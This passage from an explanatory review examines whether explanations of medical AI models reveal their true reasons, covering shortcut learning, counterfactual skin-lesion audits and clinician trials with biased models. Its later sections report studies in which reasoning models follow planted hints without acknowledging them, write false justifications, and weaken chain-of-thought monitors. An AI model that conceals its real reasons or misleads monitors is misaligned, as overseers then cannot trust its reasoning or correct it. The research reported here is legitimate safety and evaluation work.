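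Shortcuts were hard to remove even after they were found. Cropping the images to cut out the text markers did not improve results on outside data, probably because the models could use other shortcuts. Using positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period helped more, raising AUROC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80 with about a twentieth as many training images.

DeGrave believed that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, later showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray can also act as shortcuts. Both depend on the equipment and its settings. Because they affect the whole image, a heat map can't mark them as it marks a letter in the corner.

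### Five dermatology models

Heat maps have the same weakness with photographs of skin, where a lesion's colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same place. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore used counterfactuals. (The final version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).) They audited five models on the task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it:

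- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller remake of the winner of a 2020 competition

The images came from one collection of ordinary clinical photographs and another of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The audit had five steps.

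1. The researchers trained a generator, a network that alters images, for each model and each collection. It takes an image x and a target score c, and returns an altered image G(x, c). Its training rewards three things. The result should look like a real photograph, the audited model f should give it roughly the target score, and the generator should be able to undo the change:

   f(G(x, c)) ≈ c and G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x

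2. For each original image, the generator made one version that the model called benign and one that it called malignant. The researchers compared these two with each other and not with the original, so that any change the generator makes to every image would appear in both.

3. They discarded pairs that failed to fall on opposite sides of the model's threshold or that contained visible flaws. They kept an image only if its pairs passed for all five models, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical ones.

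4. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which model was involved or which version it had called malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference they saw. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs.

5. For each model, the researchers calculated how often the dermatologists had noted each feature. They assigned a feature a direction if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, or the reverse.

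The first step modifies an earlier method, which trained its generator to make images resemble real images with the same score. If lesions with high scores often appear on freckled skin, the earlier generator might add freckles even when the model ignores them. The new version only requires generated images to resemble real images in general, so training does little to encourage changes to features that don't affect the score.

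The work is slow. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so reviewing 192 images for each of five models would take a dermatologist about 24 hours.

| Feature | Typical effect on the prediction | Medical relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | Sign of melanoma |
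| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies by model | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | Doubtful, but may indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker image | Varies by model | Probably none, since it can come from lighting or colour balance |
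| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant | Not an established sign |

The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most of the pairs, more often than any other difference. These counts don't measure how strongly a feature affects a prediction. A feature may appear often because it is easy to see, is relevant to many images or is easy for the generator to change. The counts also include only differences the dermatologists could recognise and describe.

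The researchers confirmed one finding without the generator by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the models again. DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign scores, and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as the counterfactuals had indicated. The researchers could not check most other features this way because no reliable tool could, for example, add or remove a pigment pattern while leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

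The dermatologists agreed most often with Scanoma about which version looked malignant, but other models were better at identifying melanoma, so reasoning like a dermatologist's did not reliably indicate accuracy. Some errors were understandable. Scanoma called one benign lesion malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It called another benign lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

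### Poor results on more diverse patients

All five models performed poorly on 282 images from a third collection, DDI, from clinics at Stanford. None of the models had trained on these images, many of which show patients with dark skin. The audit suggests that the models' response to skin tone was one reason for the poor results. In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently pushed predictions towards malignant. The effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on images of light skin. Such a model might raise too many false alarms for patients with dark skin.

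The audit does not prove that this happened. DDI was too small to train a generator, so the researchers made no counterfactuals from it and did not examine why the models made errors on it. DDI also includes rare conditions, and its lesions are probably harder than average to diagnose because doctors had found them suspicious enough to biopsy. Even a model that did not use the surrounding skin might therefore have performed poorly.

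The darker skin in the counterfactuals could represent skin tone, dim lighting or a camera setting, and the generator can't separate them. DeGrave and colleagues point out that all of these could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers have often tuned colour for light skin. But the remedies differ, since a clinic can standardise its lighting, while dependence on skin tone would require changes to the model. Researchers could investigate the cause by adjusting the lighting and colour of the DDI images to see whether the errors disappear, or by comparing patients with different skin tones but the same diagnoses, photographed under the same conditions.

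The evidence is more direct for ModelDerm because the audit and the performance test used the same kind of image. ModelDerm did worse than the other models on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on, although some of the others had an unfair advantage because they had trained on the same collection. The counterfactuals showed that it treated darker lesions in these images as more benign, the opposite of what dermatologists do, and this mistake would directly cause missed melanomas.

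Su-In Lee, who led the work, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that heat maps are enough for many purposes and that the counterfactual method could also help in radiology and ophthalmology.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

A generator of counterfactual images is itself a network that nobody can interpret. If it tends to darken skin whenever it darkens a lesion, an auditor may attribute to the audited model a correlation that the generator introduced. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov et al., 2026) avoids this problem by building counterfactuals from pixel values that the audited model has already responded to.

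Suppose a model looks for tumours in brain scans. Software first takes scans in which the model found a tumour, covers different parts of each and records a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the positive prediction. When the model finds no tumour in a new scan, the software looks up the pixels recorded for the most similar positive scan. It then selects a small patch in the new scan and moves the patch's brightness step by step towards the recorded values until the prediction changes. If it never changes, the software tries a larger patch. The procedure gives the same result every time, and the auditor can choose where to put the patch.

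Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing models had classified as negative. It changed predictions, and its images stayed closer to the originals than images from generators did. In one example, the model had missed a tumour in a scan, and the counterfactual shows how small a change would have made the model report it.

An auditor can learn something about a model from an altered image that doesn't look like a real tumour, for instance if a meaningless grey patch changes the diagnosis. But the counterfactuals in the skin audit were meant to let dermatologists describe the changes in medical terms, and they may be unable to do that with a grey patch. Changing a patch is also a poor way to find out whether a model depends on lighting across the whole image. The method also relies on assumptions, such as the value used to cover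 pixels, since a model may respond to the covering itself. Kelly and colleagues tested a method on research models, so their results don't show how common such faults are in products.

### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

An auditor who relies on explanations could miss a model's fault that affects one group if the explanations are less faithful to the model for that group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in methods that explain a complex model by imitating it with a simpler one. LIME, for example, makes altered copies of one person's data, records the complex model's predictions for them and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions.

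They measured fidelity, which in its simplest form is the share of people for whom the simple model gives the same prediction as the complex one. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two models can agree for different reasons. But if the simple model gives a different prediction, it can't be an accurate account of the complex one. For each dataset, they calculated how far the worst group fell below the average:

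shortfall = average fidelity − fidelity in the worst group

For LIME explanations of neural networks, the largest shortfall in fidelity was 21.4 percentage points, between race groups, for predictions of whether law students would pass the bar exam. The shortfall between men and women was 6.9 points for predictions of income and 0.8 for predictions of death in intensive care. For predictions of reoffending, the shortfall between two race groups was 0.9 points. Explanations of logistic regression, which is already a simple model, had shortfalls of 2 points or less. These gaps did not show up in average fidelity, which was above 85% throughout. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

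SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores are designed to add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when the explanation used only some features, as explanations for busy readers often do.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that such errors can hide bias. Suppose a model approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points. The simple model that imitates it approves 55% of men and 50% of women, so it is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women. An auditor who examined only the simple model would find a gap of 5 points. The 15 points that disappeared are exactly the difference between the two errors:

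(55 − 50) − (60 − 40) = (55 − 60) − (50 − 40) = −15

The researchers tried to reduce the gaps in fidelity by retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not remove them. Training the other kind of explanation, a small decision tree, on equal numbers from each group did not consistently narrow the gaps. In a simulation without real experts, larger gaps in fidelity could make the accuracy of decisions differ more between groups. All four datasets were tables, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to heat maps of medical images. Balagopalan and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues, working at about the same time with different measures, also found that the quality of explanations can differ between groups.

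In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that recorded data alone can't establish whether explanations are fair to different groups. An auditor also needs assumptions about what causes what. They add that even explanations that treat groups alike are not enough if some groups are less able to understand or act on them.

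## Experiments in which the model's true reason was known

The researchers who audited the COVID-19 and skin cancer models found several things those models relied on, but they had no complete list to check their findings against. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in the training data. For example, they can print a small tag on every training X-ray that shows pneumonia and on none of the others, so that the model learns to rely on the tag. They then know why the model makes its predictions, and can check whether an explanation reveals the reason and whether people who see the explanation notice it.

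An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. A radiologist learns nothing about the fault from a heat map that leaves out the tag, however carefully they study it. Even if the heat map highlights the tag, the radiologist may follow the prediction.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They asked whether explanations would help the engineer find out. Their models had three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and naming a dog's breed from a photograph. For each faulty model, they altered the training images of a single class, such as the hand X-rays of children just before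 puberty, in one of these ways:

- a tag with a hospital's initials
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

A model trained on such images may or may not come to rely on the mark, so the researchers measured its reliance directly. They took images that had no mark and that the model did not assign to the altered class, which we can call class j. They then added the mark and ran the model again:

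score = P(model predicts j with the mark | model did not predict j without it)

If the model predicts a class other than j for 200 unmarked images, then predicts j for 180 of them once they carry the tag, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the marks, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

They tested four ways of making heat maps, a method that produces concept scores, and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on the model's error for a new image. For heat maps they made these comparisons:

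- **Known fault.** They ran the faulty model on marked images and compared its heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. High similarity means that someone who already suspects the mark can confirm the suspicion.
- **Unknown fault.** They ran the faulty and normal models on unmarked images and compared the two sets of heat maps. High similarity means that someone who looks only at unmarked images gets no warning.
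- **False alarm.** They ran the normal model on marked images and compared its heat maps with the ideal map and with the faulty model's maps. High similarity means that the heat map suggests a fault the model doesn't have.

The similarity measure is close to 0 for two unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag, the table below shows how closely the heat maps resembled the ideal map. The first number in each cell is for the faulty model and the second for the normal model.

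| Heat-map method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers are high because the heat maps tended to highlight the tag when the model relied on it, but the second numbers, for models that ignored the tag, are often nearly as high. In the dog photographs, the simplest method produced maps that were closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A heat map that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. This is a good reason to change the tag and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did in their COVID-19 audit when they swapped the side markers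 between images.

Guided Backprop came closest to the ideal map for faulty models and also produced the most misleading maps for normal ones. Earlier research cited by Adebayo and colleagues found that methods of this type produce much the same map whatever the network's later layers have learned. If so, Guided Backprop's maps may show conspicuous parts of the image more than the model's reasons.

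On unmarked images, the faulty and normal models' heat maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown fault. But a similarity of 0.35 is weak by their own scale, so the two models' maps looked different. That difference may still be useless to the engineer, who has no normal model to compare with and wouldn't know what it meant. Two normal models' maps might also differ as much, but the measure doesn't include that comparison.

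None of the four methods could reliably indicate that a model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew the blur was there. Many real shortcuts, such as the contrast and sharpness settings of a particular scanner, resemble the blur more than the tag.

Concept scores had fewer false alarms. The method requires example images of each concept, so a radiologist marked finger joints, wrists and forearm bones in the hand X-rays, and the researchers added the tag, the stripes and the blur as further concepts. When the researchers tested for these additions, the scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the faulty and normal models.

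The lists of influential training images had a different weakness. When the researchers gave the faulty model a marked image, more of the training images at the top of the list carried the same mark, even when the mark was the blur. This would be revealing to an engineer who suspected the mark, but because all the marked training images belong to one class, anyone else might see a list of images from the correct class and feel reassured.

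Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using explanations to confirm a suspected fault, generating them from images that contain the mark and for the class linked to it. But when the mark is visible, it is simpler to test the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### Who would recommend the faulty model

The researchers also recruited 200 people and asked how likely they would be to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model identified dog breeds, and the participants were not domain experts. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. A random half of the design warned people that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal, and the other half gave no warning. These were the median ratings:

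| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for finding an unknown fault, but the ratings suggest that heat maps helped slightly. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, while people who saw heat maps gave the normal model a 4 and the faulty one a 3. However, a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they seem to have made people more cautious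 without helping them tell the models apart.

A radiologist might do better than these participants, because radiologists know which parts of an image matter, but expertise could also make it easier to think of a medical reason for a strange heat map. The planted faults were also unusually simple. Each faulty model relied very heavily on one mark, whereas the COVID-19 models seem to have relied on several shortcuts, each contributing part of the prediction. People who miss a fault this strong would probably miss weaker ones too, but people who can find a printed tag with the help of an explanation might still miss a mixture of shortcuts.

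### Biased predictions shown to 457 clinicians

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment testing whether clinicians would catch a biased model by reviewing explanations of its predictions. The explanations showed the bias about as plainly as a heat map can. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

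The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's X-ray and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Each clinician was to judge two cases alone, then three with predictions from a standard model, three with predictions from a biased one, and a final case with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map with each prediction.

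The University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, specifies the biases. One version of the model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high likelihood of COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, with standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

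For the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age, then presented its heat maps as explanations of a pneumonia prediction. The maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and left the lungs dark. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the maps for the heart failure bias highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
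| --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard prediction | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard prediction and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased prediction | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased prediction and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A clinician who understood that the model had based a pneumonia prediction on bones would have had good reason to ignore it and diagnose the patient unaided. If every clinician had done this, accuracy would have returned to about 73%. Even at the favourable end of the interval, accuracy with the heat maps was 4.9 points lower than that, so the heat maps clearly did not undo the harm.

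It is less certain whether the heat maps helped at all. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The best estimate is that heat maps recovered about a fifth of the 11.3 points lost, but they could have made accuracy slightly worse or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. The experiment therefore does not establish that explanations had no effect.

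Clinicians were also 1.5 points more accurate with the standard model when they saw heat maps. If the heat maps had only made clinicians follow the model more often, accuracy with the biased model should have fallen, and it did not. This would fit a slight improvement in clinicians' judgement, but the differences for both models are small enough to be due to chance.

The Hospitalist reported that most of the harm came from a fall in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. This would be expected if clinicians followed a model that predicts disease in everyone over 80. Jabbour told the publication that the team had made the explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

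One possible reason they didn't is that few had learned to read a heat map. A clinician may take a bright area to mean "look here" and not realise that it shows what influenced the prediction. Jabbour says similarly in the University of Michigan's account that clinicians must understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates. Radiologists, or clinicians with some training in these methods, might have done better. The participants were also younger than average for their professions, with a median age of 34.

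The survey gave clinicians little chance to learn from experience. Most people would not notice from three biased cases that the model predicts pneumonia in every patient over 80, whereas a doctor using it on a geriatric ward might notice within a week. But a bias in a real product would probably be weaker and would sometimes lead to the right answer, which would make it harder to spot, both from the heat map and from a week on the ward.

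### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

Researchers can also leave a model's prediction unchanged and put a deliberate error in its explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The model's normal explanation lists the ten factors that most affected the recommendation, such as the previous day's blood glucose before lunch, and how much each raised or lowered the dose.

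Eight clinicians, four of them with no more than three years of experience, chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with the recommended dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The clinicians' average error, measured against the doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation as well, though the second drop was not statistically significant.

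In another test on 10 cases, the researchers randomly re-paired the listed items with their effects, so that the explanation might attribute a higher dose to something that should lower it. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make sense, and the clinicians did not know about the change. With these explanations, the earlier benefit shrank and sometimes turned into a loss, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

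This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and responded to their content. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, by contrast, even random highlights raised accuracy because they made people follow a good model more often. Here the nonsensical explanations may have led some clinicians to reject a good dose. That would be underreliance if judged by outcome, but it is a sensible reaction to a model that appears to reason absurdly.

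He and colleagues scored benefit by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence in it, which makes it hard to tell what happened. A clinician who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it would score lower, although doubt is the right response to a nonsensical explanation. The study had eight clinicians and ten cases, so its result is a reason to run a larger test that reports accuracy separately from confidence.

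The ordinary explanations also raise a question about faithfulness. He and colleagues added medical knowledge to the software that produces the explanations, as rules that penalise any explanation that contradicts it. One patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down the day before, and their blood glucose after lunch had risen. The original explanation indicated that this combination lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The revised one indicated that it raised the dose. The model that recommends the dose had not changed, so the revision may have corrected an error in the explanation or hidden an error in the model. Specialists judged 74% of the items fully correct after the revisions, up from 53%, but their agreement measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithfully it reflects the model.

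### Hints planted in questions

Researchers need a different kind of planted reason to test written reasoning, because written reasoning consists of sentences and may leave out anything. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before answering. Suppose such a model reads the record of the woman with the cough and diagnoses pneumonia. A researcher then adds a line saying that a senior colleague suspects heart failure. If the model switches to heart failure, the added line probably caused the switch, and the researcher can check whether the written reasoning mentions that line.

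The usual measure is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, reports an influential version of this test. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gives its acknowledgement rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025. When training rewarded models for following hints, their reasoning acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, the models often wrote false justifications for the hinted answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

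Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from a set of graduate-level science questions and from MMLU, a general test whose 57 subjects include professional medicine. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

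These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second procedure searched for keywords, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint claimed | Rate by main judge | Rate by keywords and panel |
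| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is among the least acknowledged hints according to the main judge, but among the most acknowledged according to the keyword search. One likely reason is that a model may write that a professor favours an answer, then argue for that answer on other grounds. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, while the main judge may not. Young did not have people label a sample of cases, so the study doesn't show which method is more accurate or support firm conclusions about which kinds of hint models tend to leave out.

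Differences between studies are just as large. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A hospital therefore can't use a rate from one of these tests to predict how often a medical model's reasoning will be complete. But the studies consistently show that reasoning models sometimes change their answers because of something they leave out of their written reasoning.

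Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. Using keywords alone, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers to multiple-choice questions may be too brief to mention a hint, but a clinical product that displayed a short justification and hid the working would also keep such acknowledgements from a doctor.

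Following a hint is not always a mistake. If the colleague who suspected heart failure had examined the patient, a model would be right to consider that opinion. The doctor would still need to know that it had, because a model that repeats the colleague's opinion does not provide an independent one. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If medical models behave similarly, their reasoning would rarely mention a colleague's opinion when it was helpful.

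### When a missing hint is not the whole story

A hint can also work through the written steps without appearing in them. The colleague's opinion might lead the model to write at length about the woman's swollen ankles, ignore her fever, and base its diagnosis on those steps. The steps would be a fair account of how the model got from the evidence it discussed to its answer, but not of why it chose that evidence. A paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, published in July and described by Exame, makes this argument. For some models, more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures.

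As Young describes, Lanham and colleagues instead altered the reasoning itself, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a crucial step is corrupted, the model probably did not need that step. They found that how much answers depended on the written steps varied a great deal between tasks, so a model that needs its steps for arithmetic might not need them to recognise pneumonia. This test can miss other influences, because an answer can depend on every written step and also on a hint that none of them mentions.

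Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supporting it with different arguments. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Reasoning models did better than other language models but still produced some unfaithful reasoning. Such contradictions show that the reasoning is flawed, but unlike planted hints, they don't identify what drove the answer.

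Even incomplete reasoning may help someone catch errors. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor was better at detecting misbehaviour by AI agents when it read their written reasoning than when it saw only their actions. Longer reasoning was usually more informative. However, Exame reports that reasoning had the opposite effect in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules of a security simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

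The published account of that test doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, so a weak monitor is enough to make it fail. The clinicians who saw highlighted bones and still diagnosed pneumonia had a similar problem, since the highlighting was evidence of a fault.

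### Reasoning that is never written down

Hint tests need a written account to check. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two model abilities that could make this account less useful: solving problems without writing any steps, and controlling what the written steps contain, for instance by following an instruction to leave something out.

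The OpenAI researchers found that models solve more problems without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity. A base model is a language model before its later training, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures.

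Developers routinely try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable. If the link holds, written reasoning will tend to become a less reliable guide as models improve, without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues expect this but call both abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can diagnose pneumonia without written steps may still use the steps when it writes them, much as a radiologist who could diagnose it at a glance may work through a checklist.

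A hospital could get some idea of the risk by testing a model on the same cases with and without written reasoning. If accuracy falls sharply without the reasoning, the model probably needs at least some of the steps, and errors in them deserve attention. If the answers hardly change, the model can produce them without writing out the steps, and a convincing paragraph about haze in the lower right lung may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

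## Experiments with experts: do explanations separate good advice from bad?

Ordinary models make more varied and mostly less absurd mistakes than the models that Jabbour and colleagues biased, which repeated the same kind of mistake. To study how experts handle these ordinary mistakes, researchers show them a mixture of right and wrong advice and compare several kinds of explanation. Average accuracy also rises when people just follow a good model more often, so researchers have to analyze the results for right and wrong advice separately.

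### Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4

The result most favourable to explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without support. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

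| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support (95% interval) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

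The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was also right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the answer alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The comparison with the list supports this, since radiologists followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the list. The comparison with the answer alone doesn't support it, because when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of diagnoses with the reasoning and 30.6% without it.

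Part of the advantage came from better advice, because the researchers wrote a different prompt for each format, and the prompt could change GPT-4's diagnosis as well as its explanation. Spitzer and colleagues give the example of a 59-year-old woman with a tumour in an eye that had long been blind, and further tumours in her liver and spine. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. When asked for five possibilities, it listed metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

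GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only the answer. If its diagnosis changed in only one case, the extra correct answer could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. It more likely accounts for about three, because some radiologists would have made the right diagnosis despite wrong advice.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for this difference and others, with mixed results:

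- When they accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the answer alone.
- When they accounted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the answer alone was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.
- When they accounted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, it fell to 2.5 points. This adjustment may go too far, since a longer text is part of what step-by-step reasoning offers.
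- When they used only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the answer alone. The reasoning had no significant effect.

The last comparison is the cleanest, but accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in most of those cases. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether radiologists could spot errors.

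GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the group with the reasoning must have scored below 80%. Since they accepted more than 90% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, they can have been right in at most about 37% of the cases where it was wrong. Yet they rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, so in many of these cases they must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

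### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

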